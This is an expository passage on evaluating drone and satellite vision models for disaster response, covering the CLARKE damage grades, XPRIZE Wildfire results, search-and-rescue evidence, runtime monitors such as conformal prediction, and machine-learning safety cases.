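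Training has spread faster than documented use of CLARKE. Murphy's team stood by for Hurricane Milton in October 2024, but two years later the researchers listed only Debby and Helene as CLARKE's hurricane deployments. They expected Florida to use the building model in the 2026 hurricane season, and the university describes the technology as moving into operational use there. No results appear to have been published from any disaster after Helene.

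### What nobody has measured

The most important missing figure is how often CLARKE's grades match the condition of the buildings. The researchers accept that they need to measure how well its grades agree with ground inspections before practitioners can trust it. The 2024 deployment was small enough that inspectors could have visited all of the roughly 369 buildings whose grades may have been sent out. Those visits would have shown the model's accuracy in those places to within about five percentage points.

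Even then, the result would have applied only to rural homes in one part of Florida. Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that his team had found more problems with sensors and image resolution in the deployment data than with socioeconomic factors. A resolution problem is easy to see in the three rural maps because one was much coarser than the others. But the maps offer very little basis for comparing richer and poorer neighbourhoods, so not seeing a gap between them is weak evidence that none exists.

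User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such checks. Participants in the 2026 exercise said they were satisfied with CLARKE's output, even though the road model failed on every map. They may have seen mainly the building grades, or the data manager may have warned them about the roads, so their satisfaction does not show that they could tell good output from bad.

The grades' effect on decisions is also unknown. Manzini and Gottron write that emergency managers used the 2024 grades in their response but do not identify a decision that the grades changed. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge having no meaningful measurements of the system's impact. A record of how managers used the grades would help, but it would not show what they would have done with the map alone.

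Organisers could answer that question by running an exercise with images from a past hurricane for which inspection results exist. They would give every manager the same maps, but give the model's grades to only half of the managers. They could then compare how long each group takes to choose the first streets to visit, and how many of the badly damaged houses are on those streets.

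## Wildfire trials and search-and-rescue cases

In a field test, the organisers know where every fire or hidden person is, so they can count what a system misses. Nobody could do that with the damage grades in Florida. One of the most demanding recent tests was the final of XPRIZE Wildfire, held near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. XPRIZE, a non-profit, offers large cash awards for solving technical problems. Its $11 million wildfire competition had one track for detecting fires from space and another for systems that find and put out fires on their own.

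### The task in Alaska

Each team monitored the test area for eight hours while the organisers lit up to three small fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). To win, a team had to detect a high-risk fire anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within 10 minutes, without disturbing any decoy fires, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*, published before the finals. No human could intervene. An independent panel of experts in firefighting, aviation and emergency management judged the results. The area's size is slightly uncertain because the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives it as 700 square kilometres.

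In *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem reports from the site that the decoys were barbecues and campfires lit by volunteers from the University of Alaska. A barbecue is a real fire, so a heat sensor alone cannot reject it. The software has to judge from the fire's size and surroundings whether it is likely to spread. A student team that lost in the semifinals had trained a model on 40,000 images to tell high-risk fires from decoys, and used thermal cameras to confirm that something was burning (the University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss*).

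The test was also realistic in how little of it contained fire. Three ten-minute fires took up 30 of the 480 minutes, or 6%, whereas a quarter of the images in the AIDERv2 experiment showed fire. A camera that takes one image per second would record about 27,000 images in the other 450 minutes. At the 1.2% false alarm rate implied by GlimmerNet's test results, about 320 of those images would trigger false alarms. A system that sends a drone after every alarm would run out of charged batteries long before the eight hours ended.

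### The results

XPRIZE chose five finalists in January, but only two of them completed the test. FireSwarm Solutions withdrew to focus on selling its product, and Data Blanket also dropped out. Wildfire Quest, a partnership of high school students and drone companies, withdrew hours before its turn, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why. AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalist teams from the UK and Australia, filled one of the vacant places a few weeks before the finals.

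That left three teams, which looked for fires in different ways:

- Anduril, a US defence company, used an infrared camera on a tower and several aircraft with thermal and other sensors. Its software combined their reports and sent the nearest suppression drone.
- Dryad Networks, a German company, used 170 solar-powered sensors that detect the gases from smouldering wood. A drone with infrared and optical cameras then checked the location.
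- AURA Foresight put cameras on boom lifts to look for smoke and estimated the fire's position from the directions in which two or more cameras saw it. A small drone then used thermal images to tell the fire from a decoy.

XPRIZE's recap describes the equipment but gives no scores, and the copy of its award release published by MyRadar (2026), a winner in the satellite track, has no results by team. The table therefore combines Mouallem's report with two weaker sources, EcoPortal's news article *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) and Dryad Networks' own press release, *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026). A dash means that none of these sources establishes the detail.

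| Team | Fires found | Fires missed | Fires put out in time | Response to decoys | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Apparently 1 | 2 | 0 | – | $1.2 million, plus a $1 million bonus for detection |
| Dryad Networks | At least 1 | – | 0 | Ignored them all, according to the company | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | At least 1 | – | 0 | – | $500,000 |

After Anduril missed its first two fires and had less than two hours left, the judges let it choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, and trying to find one more fire. It tried again and seems to have succeeded, since EcoPortal reports that all three teams passed the detection part. Two teams attacked a fire, but neither put one out completely within the time limit, so XPRIZE did not award the grand prize.

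Anduril won the bonus for accurate detection, although it is the only team known to have missed two fires. The judges may have given weight to how precisely a team located a fire or how few false alarms it raised, so the bonus is weak evidence of the share of fires Anduril's system would find.

According to EcoPortal's headline, the systems told real fires from decoys in under 10 minutes. This is doubtful for Dryad, because the company says it detected and confirmed the fire within 12 minutes. Its claim to have ignored all the decoys is also hard to interpret without a full count of the fires it missed, because a system that detected nothing would ignore every decoy too.

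### Which part failed

The system could have missed a fire in this test for reasons other than a vision model's error. Mouallem writes that Anduril struggled to get its machines to agree about what they were seeing. That could mean that the cameras never recorded the fire, that a model received images of the fire but classified them as not showing one, or that the software failed to match reports of the same fire from different aircraft. More training images might help in the second case but not in the other two. Anduril could identify the cause by checking the stored images and alerts from the minutes after each ignition.

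Dryad's result is also weak evidence about vision models, because gas sensors made the first detection and cameras only confirmed and located the fire. If the 170 sensors had been spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, each would have covered about six square kilometres, so how quickly one reacted would have depended heavily on the wind. AURA's system relied on cameras throughout, which makes it the most relevant of the three to this question, but its published results are the most limited.

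The time limit was hard to meet even with perfect detection. Suppose sensors find a fire in three minutes and a drone takes off at once and flies at 20 metres per second. In the remaining seven minutes it can travel

7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 metres.

A circle with that radius covers about 222 square kilometres, or 22% of the test area. A team would need at least five launch sites to reach every point, and the drone would still arrive with no time left to put out the fire. An agency that wants a faster response might therefore gain more from extra hangars than from a better model.

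Suppression failed separately. Dryad says its drone sprayed the fire accurately, and its suppression drones can carry up to 100 litres. Anduril's drones dropped balls of fire retardant. The company that makes Dryad's system accepts that such loads are useless against an established fire, so each minute of delay in detecting a fire makes suppression less likely to work.

Several problems came from logistics and regulation rather than the machines' performance in the air. Dryad had to postpone its test because equipment arrived late. Wildfire Quest improvised with vacuum-sealed bags after the FAA did not approve its original suppressant capsule. Such problems would also delay a fire service, but testing a vision model on stored images cannot reveal them.

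The decoys matter most for a drone that drops its load without human approval. A hundred litres of water weighs 100 kilograms, and people usually sit close to a campfire, so a mistaken drop could injure them. Dryad plans pilot operations in 2027 and a commercial launch in 2028. Before then, an agency should ask how often the system has dropped water on a harmless fire, and how many decoys the company counted to get that figure.

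### Why this is better evidence than a demonstration

Dryad Networks had already demonstrated its system at its own event in 2025. The company reported that its sensors detected the fire within three minutes and that a drone extinguished it less than 12 minutes after ignition, a result it called groundbreaking. In Alaska, Dryad took up to 12 minutes just to detect and confirm a fire, which counted as a failure under the rules.

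Those rules were public long before the test. The Jackson School of Geosciences at the University of Texas described the 10-minute limit and the 1,000 square kilometres in 2025, before the semifinals, so nobody could change the definition of success after seeing the results. In a demonstration, by contrast, the company can choose the place, the day and the size of the fire, leave out anything that might cause a false alarm, and decide not to publicise a failed attempt.

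XPRIZE also held a demonstration day in Alaska, with a smaller version of the test fire. Guests watched one of Dryad's drones drop its water, which showed that the drone could release water over a target but did not test the hardest part of the task.

The competition still has some of the weaknesses of a demonstration. Teams that expected to fail could withdraw, so the three that remained may have been better prepared than the original five. The organiser depends on sponsors and has an interest in reporting progress. It called the results breakthroughs in its award release, although no team completed the task. The test took place at one site in mid-June, when interior Alaska has more than 20 hours of daylight, so it provides little evidence about finding fires at night.

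### How little three trials can show

Suppose Anduril's system finds each test fire with probability p, and that its three attempts were independent. It found one fire in three, so the obvious estimate of p is 33%. An analyst can treat other values of p as implausible if they would make this result very unlikely.

If p is very low, finding even one fire is unlikely. The chance of finding at least one is

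1 − (1 − p)³,

which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.8%. If p is very high, finding only one is unlikely. The chance of finding one or none is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²,

which falls to 2.5% when p is about 91%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.8 to 91%. The test is consistent with a system that almost never works and with one that finds nine fires in ten but had a bad day.

Even a system that found all three fires could miss up to 63% of future fires, by the formula used earlier for unseen disasters. Lowering that limit to 10% would require finding 29 fires in a row, which would take ten test days with three fires each.

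The assumption that the attempts were independent is also doubtful. One badly configured sensor could have caused both of Anduril's misses, in which case they count as little more than a single failure. If its engineers fixed something before the third attempt, that attempt tested a different system. Pooling the three teams' fires would give a larger sample, but it would measure the average performance of three systems, which would not help a fire service buying one of them.

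### Missing people found by software

Much of the public evidence on search and rescue consists of single cases. In one well-known case, Nicola Ivaldo, a surgeon, disappeared on Monviso, a mountain in north-west Italy, in September 2024. In July 2025, mountain rescuers flew two drones over the area and took about 2,600 photographs. Software picked out a small red spot, which turned out to be his helmet, and the rescuers recovered his body.

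The case shows that software can point a team to an object that fills only a small part of one photograph among thousands. A person who spent five seconds on each of 2,600 photographs would need about 3.6 hours, and after the first hour might be tired enough to overlook a few red pixels. If the software had flagged one in 20, checking those 130 would have taken about 11 minutes.

But Ivaldo had been missing for ten months, so searchers could accept many false alarms and a delay of a day or two, which they could not do when looking for an injured hiker at dusk. The find also depended on the colour of his helmet, because software that looks for unusual colours would probably have missed a grey one among grey rocks. A thermal camera would not have helped, because his body had lost its heat months earlier.

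The search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan is a rare documented case of a detector missing people in photographs. Researchers could identify the misses only because the people were members of the search party and were plainly visible.

Other teams could deliberately use the same method by counting how many searchers the model marks, since most searches on foot put several people with known positions in front of the drone's camera. This would overestimate the model's ability to find a casualty, because searchers wear bright jackets and stand upright, while a casualty may lie half under a bush. However, a model that misses the searchers is very unlikely to find the casualty.

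### Why published cases favour successes

Newspapers and software companies have reason to publicize a rescue, but little reason to publicize a search in which the model found nothing, and the missing person's family may not want it discussed. This can greatly distort the published record. Suppose teams use detection software in 100 searches and it finds the person in 20. If 15 of the successes and 4 of the 80 failures become public, the published success rate is 79%, when the true rate is 20%.

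| | All searches | Published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software found the person | 20 | 15 |
| Software did not find the person | 80 | 4 |
| Success rate | 20% | 79% |

Every published case in this example is true, but together they are badly misleading. More case reports would not correct this, because they would be selected in the same way.

Even the true 20% would not be the model's recall, because in some of the 80 failures the drone never photographed the person. If someone later finds the person by other means, the team can check whether any earlier photograph covered that location and whether the model marked it. The model missed the person if they were visible in the photograph and it marked nothing.

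A service that uses drones as often as the Norwegian Red Cross could get a useful estimate of recall within a year or two by recording this check after every search. It would also need to keep the photographs from unsuccessful searches, even though these seem the least worth paying to store.

### Field tests with hidden people

Researchers can avoid the filter by hiding volunteers or dummies and reporting every flight. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) did so in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests using airborne optical sectioning*. Their drone takes thermal images from many points along its path. Software aligns the images so that the ground matches, then averages them. Branches are well above the ground, so they appear in a different place in each aligned image and blur, while a person on the ground stays in focus.

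In 17 flights over several types of forest, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people, a recall of 90% (95% confidence interval about 77 to 97%, if the finds were independent). It found 30 of 34 people when it followed a fixed path, and all eight when it could turn back to check uncertain detections. Turning back may well improve recall, but a drone with the fixed-path recall would also find all eight about 37% of the time.

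The averaging works because one clear view through the leaves is often too much to hope for. Suppose each image has a 20% chance of showing enough of the person to recognise. Ten images with independent gaps would give a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

that at least one does. Neighbouring images share many of the same gaps, so the real gain from ten images is smaller, and under a closed canopy there may be no gap at all.

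The higher a drone flies, the fewer pixels a person fills in its photographs. If each pixel covers one centimetre of ground from a height of 40 metres, a person lying down, about 1.7 metres long and half a metre wide, fills roughly 8,500 pixels. That falls to about 2,100 at 80 metres and 940 at 120 metres. But each photograph from 120 metres covers nine times as much ground as one from 40. A team with one battery left may reasonably accept a lower chance of recognising the person in order to photograph the whole search area.

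A single recall figure does not show these differences. Three heights, three kinds of vegetation and two colours of clothing make 18 combinations, so 42 hidden people would provide only two or three for each. An average recall of 90% could include a combination in which the drone misses nearly everyone, such as dark clothing under dense trees from 120 metres. Search teams need to know this before they mark a wood as cleared.

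## Catching errors during use

A trained model returns an answer for every image, including images it cannot handle. On the shrunken map of Dekle Beach, the damage model still graded all 46 buildings, and the researchers had to recognise themselves that the grades were invalid. A runtime monitor automates this kind of judgement. It checks a model during use and warns or intervenes when the output should not be trusted.

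A warning is useful only if it leads to a sensible response. Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that the right response depends on the cause. A backup camera may solve the problem if a camera fault has spoiled the picture, but if the picture shows something the model has no label for, a sharper picture will not help and a person has to decide.

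### Checks before the model runs

The easiest monitor to run checks whether basic facts about an image fall within the range of the model's training data. A rule to reject any map coarser than those in the training data would have stopped the Dekle Beach map before the model produced any grades. The obvious remedy is to ask the field team for the full-size file.

Such a rule would miss some problems. If someone enlarges a shrunken map, the file has small pixels but no fine detail, so the software would also have to measure sharpness. The Pennsylvania images would have passed the check too, although the model did poorly on them.

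Software could move each building outline about a metre in several directions and recount the pixel labels each time. If a building's grade changes, it depends on the exact position of the outline, so a person should look at that building first. This check does not correct the grades, but Manzini and Gottron report that their institute is continuing a student team's work on vision models that align outlines with drone images.

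The same idea extends to light, height and weather. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) describes a monitor that checks some of the operating conditions a drone's person detector was designed for. A list of such conditions for CLARKE could include the height of the sun, since shadows caused some of its errors in the 2026 exercise.

### Confidence thresholds

Most classifiers give each label a probability, and the simplest monitor of the output rejects an image when the highest probability is too low. The network first computes a raw score z for each label, then converts the scores with the softmax function:

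p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a model that knows only earthquake, flood, fire and normal scenes processes a picture of a landslide, and its raw scores are 6, 2, 1 and 1. The probability of "earthquake" is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 97%.

The model's probabilities must add up to 100% across its four labels, so none is left for "something else". The 97% reflects how far "earthquake" is ahead of the other three labels, and a 90% threshold would not catch the mistake.

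Temperature scaling can make the probabilities more realistic by dividing every raw score by a number T, chosen using labelled images. With T = 2, the 97% above becomes 77%. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, fitted T for three networks on frames from drone videos. The two smaller networks needed a T below 1 because their probabilities had been too low, while the largest needed a T above 1 because its probabilities had been too high. Before scaling, an 80% threshold would therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy on different networks. A T chosen on past disasters also may not suit the next one.

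A system can also use two confidence thresholds. In the drone search described by *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a detection above the higher threshold stops the drone until the operator has dealt with the alert. A detection between the two makes the drone scan further around the object and gives the operator a temporary alert to check if there is time. If the extra scanning does not raise the confidence enough, the drone dismisses the detection. This saves the operator's attention, but a detection of someone lying under dense trees may never reach the higher threshold, and a detection below the lower one produces no alert.

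### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an image differs from the training data. Many detectors use the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes before giving an answer. One method draws a box around the feature values of the training images and rejects any new image whose values fall outside it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject a model's wrong answers rather than unfamiliar images, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It is also unclear where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar lies. When the researchers brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious boundary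 at any step.

Their accuracy figures show what even a perfect detector would do. Suppose it receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 from the second brightening step.

| Photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 937 | 63 |
| 1,000 brightened | 552 | 448 |

The detector rejects all the brightened photographs and accepts all the originals. It catches 448 of the 511 errors (88%) but also discards 552 correct answers.

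Guérin and colleagues ran this test in 54 scenarios, pairing each of two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some were degraded and some were adversarial examples. New kinds of object are the most favorable case for the detector, because the network is wrong about all of those pictures by definition. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more with degraded pictures and adversarial examples.

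The researchers also ranked six real monitors by errors caught and by unfamiliar images caught, and the two rankings differed. Published scores usually measure unfamiliar images caught, so an agency that relies on them might not choose the monitor that catches the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

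The experiments used everyday pictures, but the argument matters even more for disasters. The 7% figure depends on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and after a new disaster in a new region, nearly every image may be unfamiliar. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then catch nearly every error by rejecting nearly every image from the flight, leaving the emergency manager with almost no grades.

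One practical advantage of measuring unfamiliarity is that software can do it immediately, whereas counting errors requires correct labels. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of monitors and counting how many wrong answers the monitor catches. For a damage model, that means testing the monitor on whole disasters held out of training.

A similar gap appears in monitoring a drone's flight. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) report that their monitor detected uncertain flight behaviour with up to 96% precision and 93% recall, but the same approach predicted unsafe states with at most 74% precision and 87% recall. It could still warn up to 50 seconds ahead, long enough for a pilot to take over.

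### SafeML and the SESAME drones

SafeML compares groups of images instead of judging each one separately. It takes the most recent images from the drone, called a sliding window, and measures the statistical distance between them and a reference set of training images. One common distance of this kind, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is

D = max_x | F_train(x) − F_window(x) |.

F(x) is the share of images in which some feature, such as brightness, is at most x. If 20% of training images but 70% of recent ones are darker than a certain level, D is at least 0.5.

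A window of images can reveal a gradual change, such as falling light, that isn't obvious in any single image. But one bad image among 50 barely changes the window's distance from the training set, so SafeML is poorly suited to catching individual errors. It may also raise false alarms when a drone circles one house, because the window fills with nearly identical images. These will differ from any varied training set even if the model grades the house correctly.

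In *Multi-Partner Project*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) tested SafeML with a system of three search drones as part of SESAME, a European project on dependable robots. They combined it with DeepKnowledge, which examines the activity inside the network, and SINADRA, which estimates how serious it would be to miss a person in the current situation. If the risk is high, the drone scans the area again at once, and if it is low, the drone moves on.

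In the search test, the monitors' uncertainty exceeded 90% when a drone flew high, which triggered a descent. At the lower altitude, uncertainty fell to about 75% and the person detector was 99.8% accurate. Nikolaou and colleagues credit the SESAME tools with this accuracy but do not report the accuracy before the descent, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The descent also made people larger in the image, so flying low from the start might have worked just as well.

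The uncertainty figure is also hard to use. An operator could easily take "75% uncertainty" to mean that the detector is wrong three times out of four, when it is right 99.8% of the time at that level. The researchers do not report a false alarm rate, how much computing power the monitors need, or how many people or images the accuracy figure covers. The test shows that a monitor can trigger a sensible manoeuvre, but not how often it would trigger one needlessly or fail to trigger one when the detector was wrong.

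### Monitors for emergency landing

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) report more complete figures for a different drone task in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*. They built a system that helps a failing drone find a place to land in a city. A network labels the pixels of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and software proposes landing zones away from roads, cars and buildings. A monitor then accepts or rejects each zone.

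The network works on a shrunken image, because the full-size one would take about a minute. The basic monitor runs the same network again at full resolution, but only on a small patch around the proposed zone. The researchers tried two additions:

- A doubt rule rejects a zone if the network gives both a safe and an unsafe label a probability above 25% anywhere in it.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain.

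They tested the monitors on 70 city images taken from about 50 metres, and again after adding artificial fog, blur and camera faults.

| Images | Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Seconds added per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| Unaltered | With doubt rule | 89.6% | 18.7% | 2.5 |
| Unaltered | With dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 34.5 |
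| Fog | Full-resolution check | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| Fog | With doubt rule | 78.3% | 30.2% | 0.7 |
| Fog | With dropout | 65.7% | 20.3% | 28.9 |
| Motion blur | Full-resolution check | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.6 |
| Motion blur | With doubt rule | 96.6% | 53.7% | 0.6 |

Dropout added about half a minute and changed almost nothing. Guerin and colleagues suggest that their network had too few layers suited to the method, so dropout might work better in other networks. But a half-minute delay is probably too long for a failing drone.

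In fog, the basic monitor missed 34% of the unsafe zones, compared with 18% in unaltered images. It uses the same camera and network as the system it checks, so fog that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other. An independent source, such as a road map, would not have this weakness. In the team's earlier paper, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), the monitor caught large areas of road that the model had overlooked but missed many others. The paper proposes adding public databases in future work.

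The doubt rule rejected more of the unsafe zones but usually made the final choice of landing zone worse. Guerin and colleagues measured how much each monitor reduced the danger of the zone finally chosen, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible reduction. On unaltered images, the basic monitor scored 0.144 and the version with the doubt rule scored 0.122. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one, or force it to open a parachute where it is. A monitor for damage grades has a similar trade-off, because every grade it withholds leaves a gap in the manager's map.

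It helps to define an error by its consequences. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) do this in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They propose estimating the probability that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the line. This estimate could support a safety case and, during use, a switch to a backup. The equivalent for damage assessment would be the probability that a street's count of destroyed houses is wrong by more than a stated number.

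### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. It needs a trained model and some labelled images that the model was not trained on, called calibration images. Suppose an agency has 99 calibration images and accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. For each calibration image, the software computes the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
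2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It picks the score at position k. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the rule as k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ for N calibration images and an error rate of ε, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, it keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

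If the 90th score is 0.65, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 35%. An image with 48% for flood, 37% for normal, 10% for earthquake and 5% for fire gets the set {flood, normal}, and a person should look at it. An image with 92% for fire gets {fire}.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be larger.

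The 90% rate is an average over possible draws of calibration images. With only 99 images, the true rate for one draw will usually lie between about 83 and 95%. The 90% is also an average over classes. If one image in ten shows fire, the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of the other images and only 45% of the fire images, and the overall rate would still be 90%. An agency that cares most about fires should calibrate on fire images separately.

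The guarantee can fail in a new disaster. Suppose unfamiliar roofs lower the model's probabilities for correct labels, so that only 70% of those labels score 0.65 or less. The sets then contain the correct label 70% of the time, though the software still reports 90%. Larger sets may give some warning, but when the model is confidently wrong, it produces a set with one wrong label that looks the same as a reliable one.

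Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the method on single frames from YouTube drone videos in seven classes, including fires, floods, landslides and earthquake damage. The experiment used 50 random splits, each with 386 training images, 261 calibration images and 112 test images. With the smallest network and a target error rate of 10%, the prediction sets contained the correct label for 91% of test images on average and held an average of 1.75 labels. The worst split reached only 83%, though chance alone causes some variation with 112 test images. A more cautious scoring method reached 95%, with 2.48 labels per set.

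The larger sets were sometimes informative. For example, an image of a road accident lit like a fire got both "fire" and "traffic collision", which fairly describes the uncertainty. But every split drew its calibration and test images from the same collection, so the experiment satisfied the method's main assumption by design. It doesn't show how the method would perform on a disaster missing from the calibration images.

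An agency could restore the guarantee by having someone grade 99 buildings picked at random from the new disaster's map, then calibrating on those grades. The grading would take about three minutes at the pace of the CRASAR-U-DROIDs volunteers, or perhaps an hour if done carefully. The guarantee would then cover the rest of that map, provided the buildings were a random sample and not just those on the nearest street. It would still cover only agreement with grades given from the air, not with an inspector's grades.

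### How people search drone images

A monitor that sends doubtful images to a person relies on that person to see what the model missed. *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) measured how well people find others in drone images without machine cues. Online workers searched about 5,000 images of actors, some of whom were partly hidden, taken from 10 to 90 metres away. Their accuracy fell as the distance grew and as more of the actor was hidden, the same conditions under which vision models fail.

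At 30 metres, workers needed about 18 seconds to search an image covering 2,500 square metres, while a model could take under a tenth of a second. Covering one square kilometre would take 400 such images without overlap, or two hours of viewing. Real searches are probably harder, because the workers knew every image contained a person, while a volunteer who has looked at 300 empty images has much less reason to keep looking closely.

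*Why drones and AI can't quickly find missing flood victims yet*, an article in The African Mirror by researchers who study drones in disasters, gives a higher estimate of viewing time: one to three minutes per high-resolution image. At that rate, one person would need 17 to 50 hours to view 1,000 images. The researchers consider current AI systems inadequate for finding flood victims without human help and argue that people and models should work together.

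*Investigating Methods for Integrating Unmanned Aerial Systems in Search and Rescue Operations* (Weldon and Hupy, 2020) describes a field experiment at Purdue University that compared people searching drone images with and without software. Someone hid clothes and a dressed mannequin in a forest, and a drone photographed the area. Ten students searched the 1,075 images by eye, and another four used Loc8, a program that marks pixels of a chosen colour. The table leaves out one object that even the person who hid it could not find in the images.

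| | Ten students by eye | Four students with Loc8 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of six | 5 | 3 |
| Time to the last find | Under 30 minutes | About 36 minutes |
| Person-minutes per find | Under 60 | About 48 |
| Person-minutes per find, including setup | Under 60 | About 99 |

Weldon and Hupy conclude that the software group needed less labour per find, but they leave out the 38 minutes the group spent choosing colours. Including that time reverses the result. Setup time would matter less in a search with many more images. The groups also differed in size and experience, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the software.

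The students who searched by eye were tired and bored after an hour. They raised four false alarms before their fifth and last find, and ten after it. The software did not tire, but shadows changed the colours it was looking for. It also skipped images with an extremely large number of matching pixels to reduce false alarms. It would therefore overlook a missing person in such an image, even though nobody had decided to exclude that image.

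Software does not always make the work faster, either. Norwegian People's Aid's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compared manual and AI-assisted analysis of drone images used to identify areas likely to contain mines, in a six-week trial with its staff in Ukraine in 2025. AI assistance did not significantly increase the absolute speed of the work. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* reports that neither the Loc8 software nor viewing by eye found any sign of Patricia Wu-Murad in the search for her.

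### When cues make people less careful

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. In one experiment, people searched for targets using a head-mounted display that gave them cues, which for some participants were wrong in 17% of trials. Cues showing a target's location helped most overall, but people followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. Better cues may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

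The order in which a searcher sees the images and the model's marks could matter a great deal. Suppose a model marks 80% of the people visible in a set of images, an unaided searcher spots 70%, and the searcher confirms 95% of the model's correct marks. Suppose also that the searcher spots only 30% of the people in unmarked images if the marks are visible from the start, because an unmarked image seems safe to skip. If the model's misses and the searcher's are independent, the results are as follows.

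| Procedure | People found |
|---|---|
| Searcher works alone | 70% |
| Searcher checks only the marked images | 76% |
| Searcher views all images with the marks visible | 82% |
| Searcher views all images without marks, then checks the marks | 93% |

The last procedure finds the most people, but it takes the full viewing time that the model was supposed to save. A search team could reserve it for the area where the missing person is most likely to be and check only marked images elsewhere. The real gain would be smaller than in the table, since a person under dense trees is hard for both the searcher and the model to detect.

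Checking a random sample of a model's results can reveal common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a fifth of a map's damage grades are wrong, a random sample of 50 buildings will contain about ten errors, which is enough to warn a manager. The 2024 deployment, where people checked every grade, would have been too small to need sampling. But if a missing hiker appears in five of 10,000 unmarked images, a random sample of 500 has a 23% chance of including any of those five.

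## Safety cases, standards and law

Before a model is used, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. In industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control, developers often have to support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For example, the broad claim might be that a fire detector is safe to use on summer patrols. A test in which the detector found 96 of 100 fires supports that claim only if the test fires resemble those on real patrols, the labels are correct and crews can cope with the false alarms. Each condition becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) argues that writing the argument down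 makes it easier for assessors and regulators to challenge.

Engineers have long written safety cases for ordinary software, but the older methods do not suit machine learning. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*: engineers cannot break a requirement such as "recognise a fire" down into lines of code, people cannot read a trained network to predict what it will do, and the usual measures of test coverage mean little for a network.

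### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) introduced a method designed for trained models. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It covers a single component, such as a fire detector, and the rest of the system needs its own safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

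1. Scoping. The developers describe the component, the system around it and the place of use. They also list the dangers it could contribute to, such as crews not hearing about a fire.
2. Requirements. They turn each danger into a limit they can measure, such as finding 95% of fires, and list the conditions in which the limit must hold, such as haze or low sun.
3. Data. They write down what images they need, then check that their collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
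4. Learning. They train several candidate models, record their choices and pick one using an internal test set.
5. Verification. The chosen model faces new images that played no part in its development. Mathematical proofs can supplement these tests.
6. Deployment. The developers install the model on the real hardware, test it again there and watch for changes that break their original assumptions.

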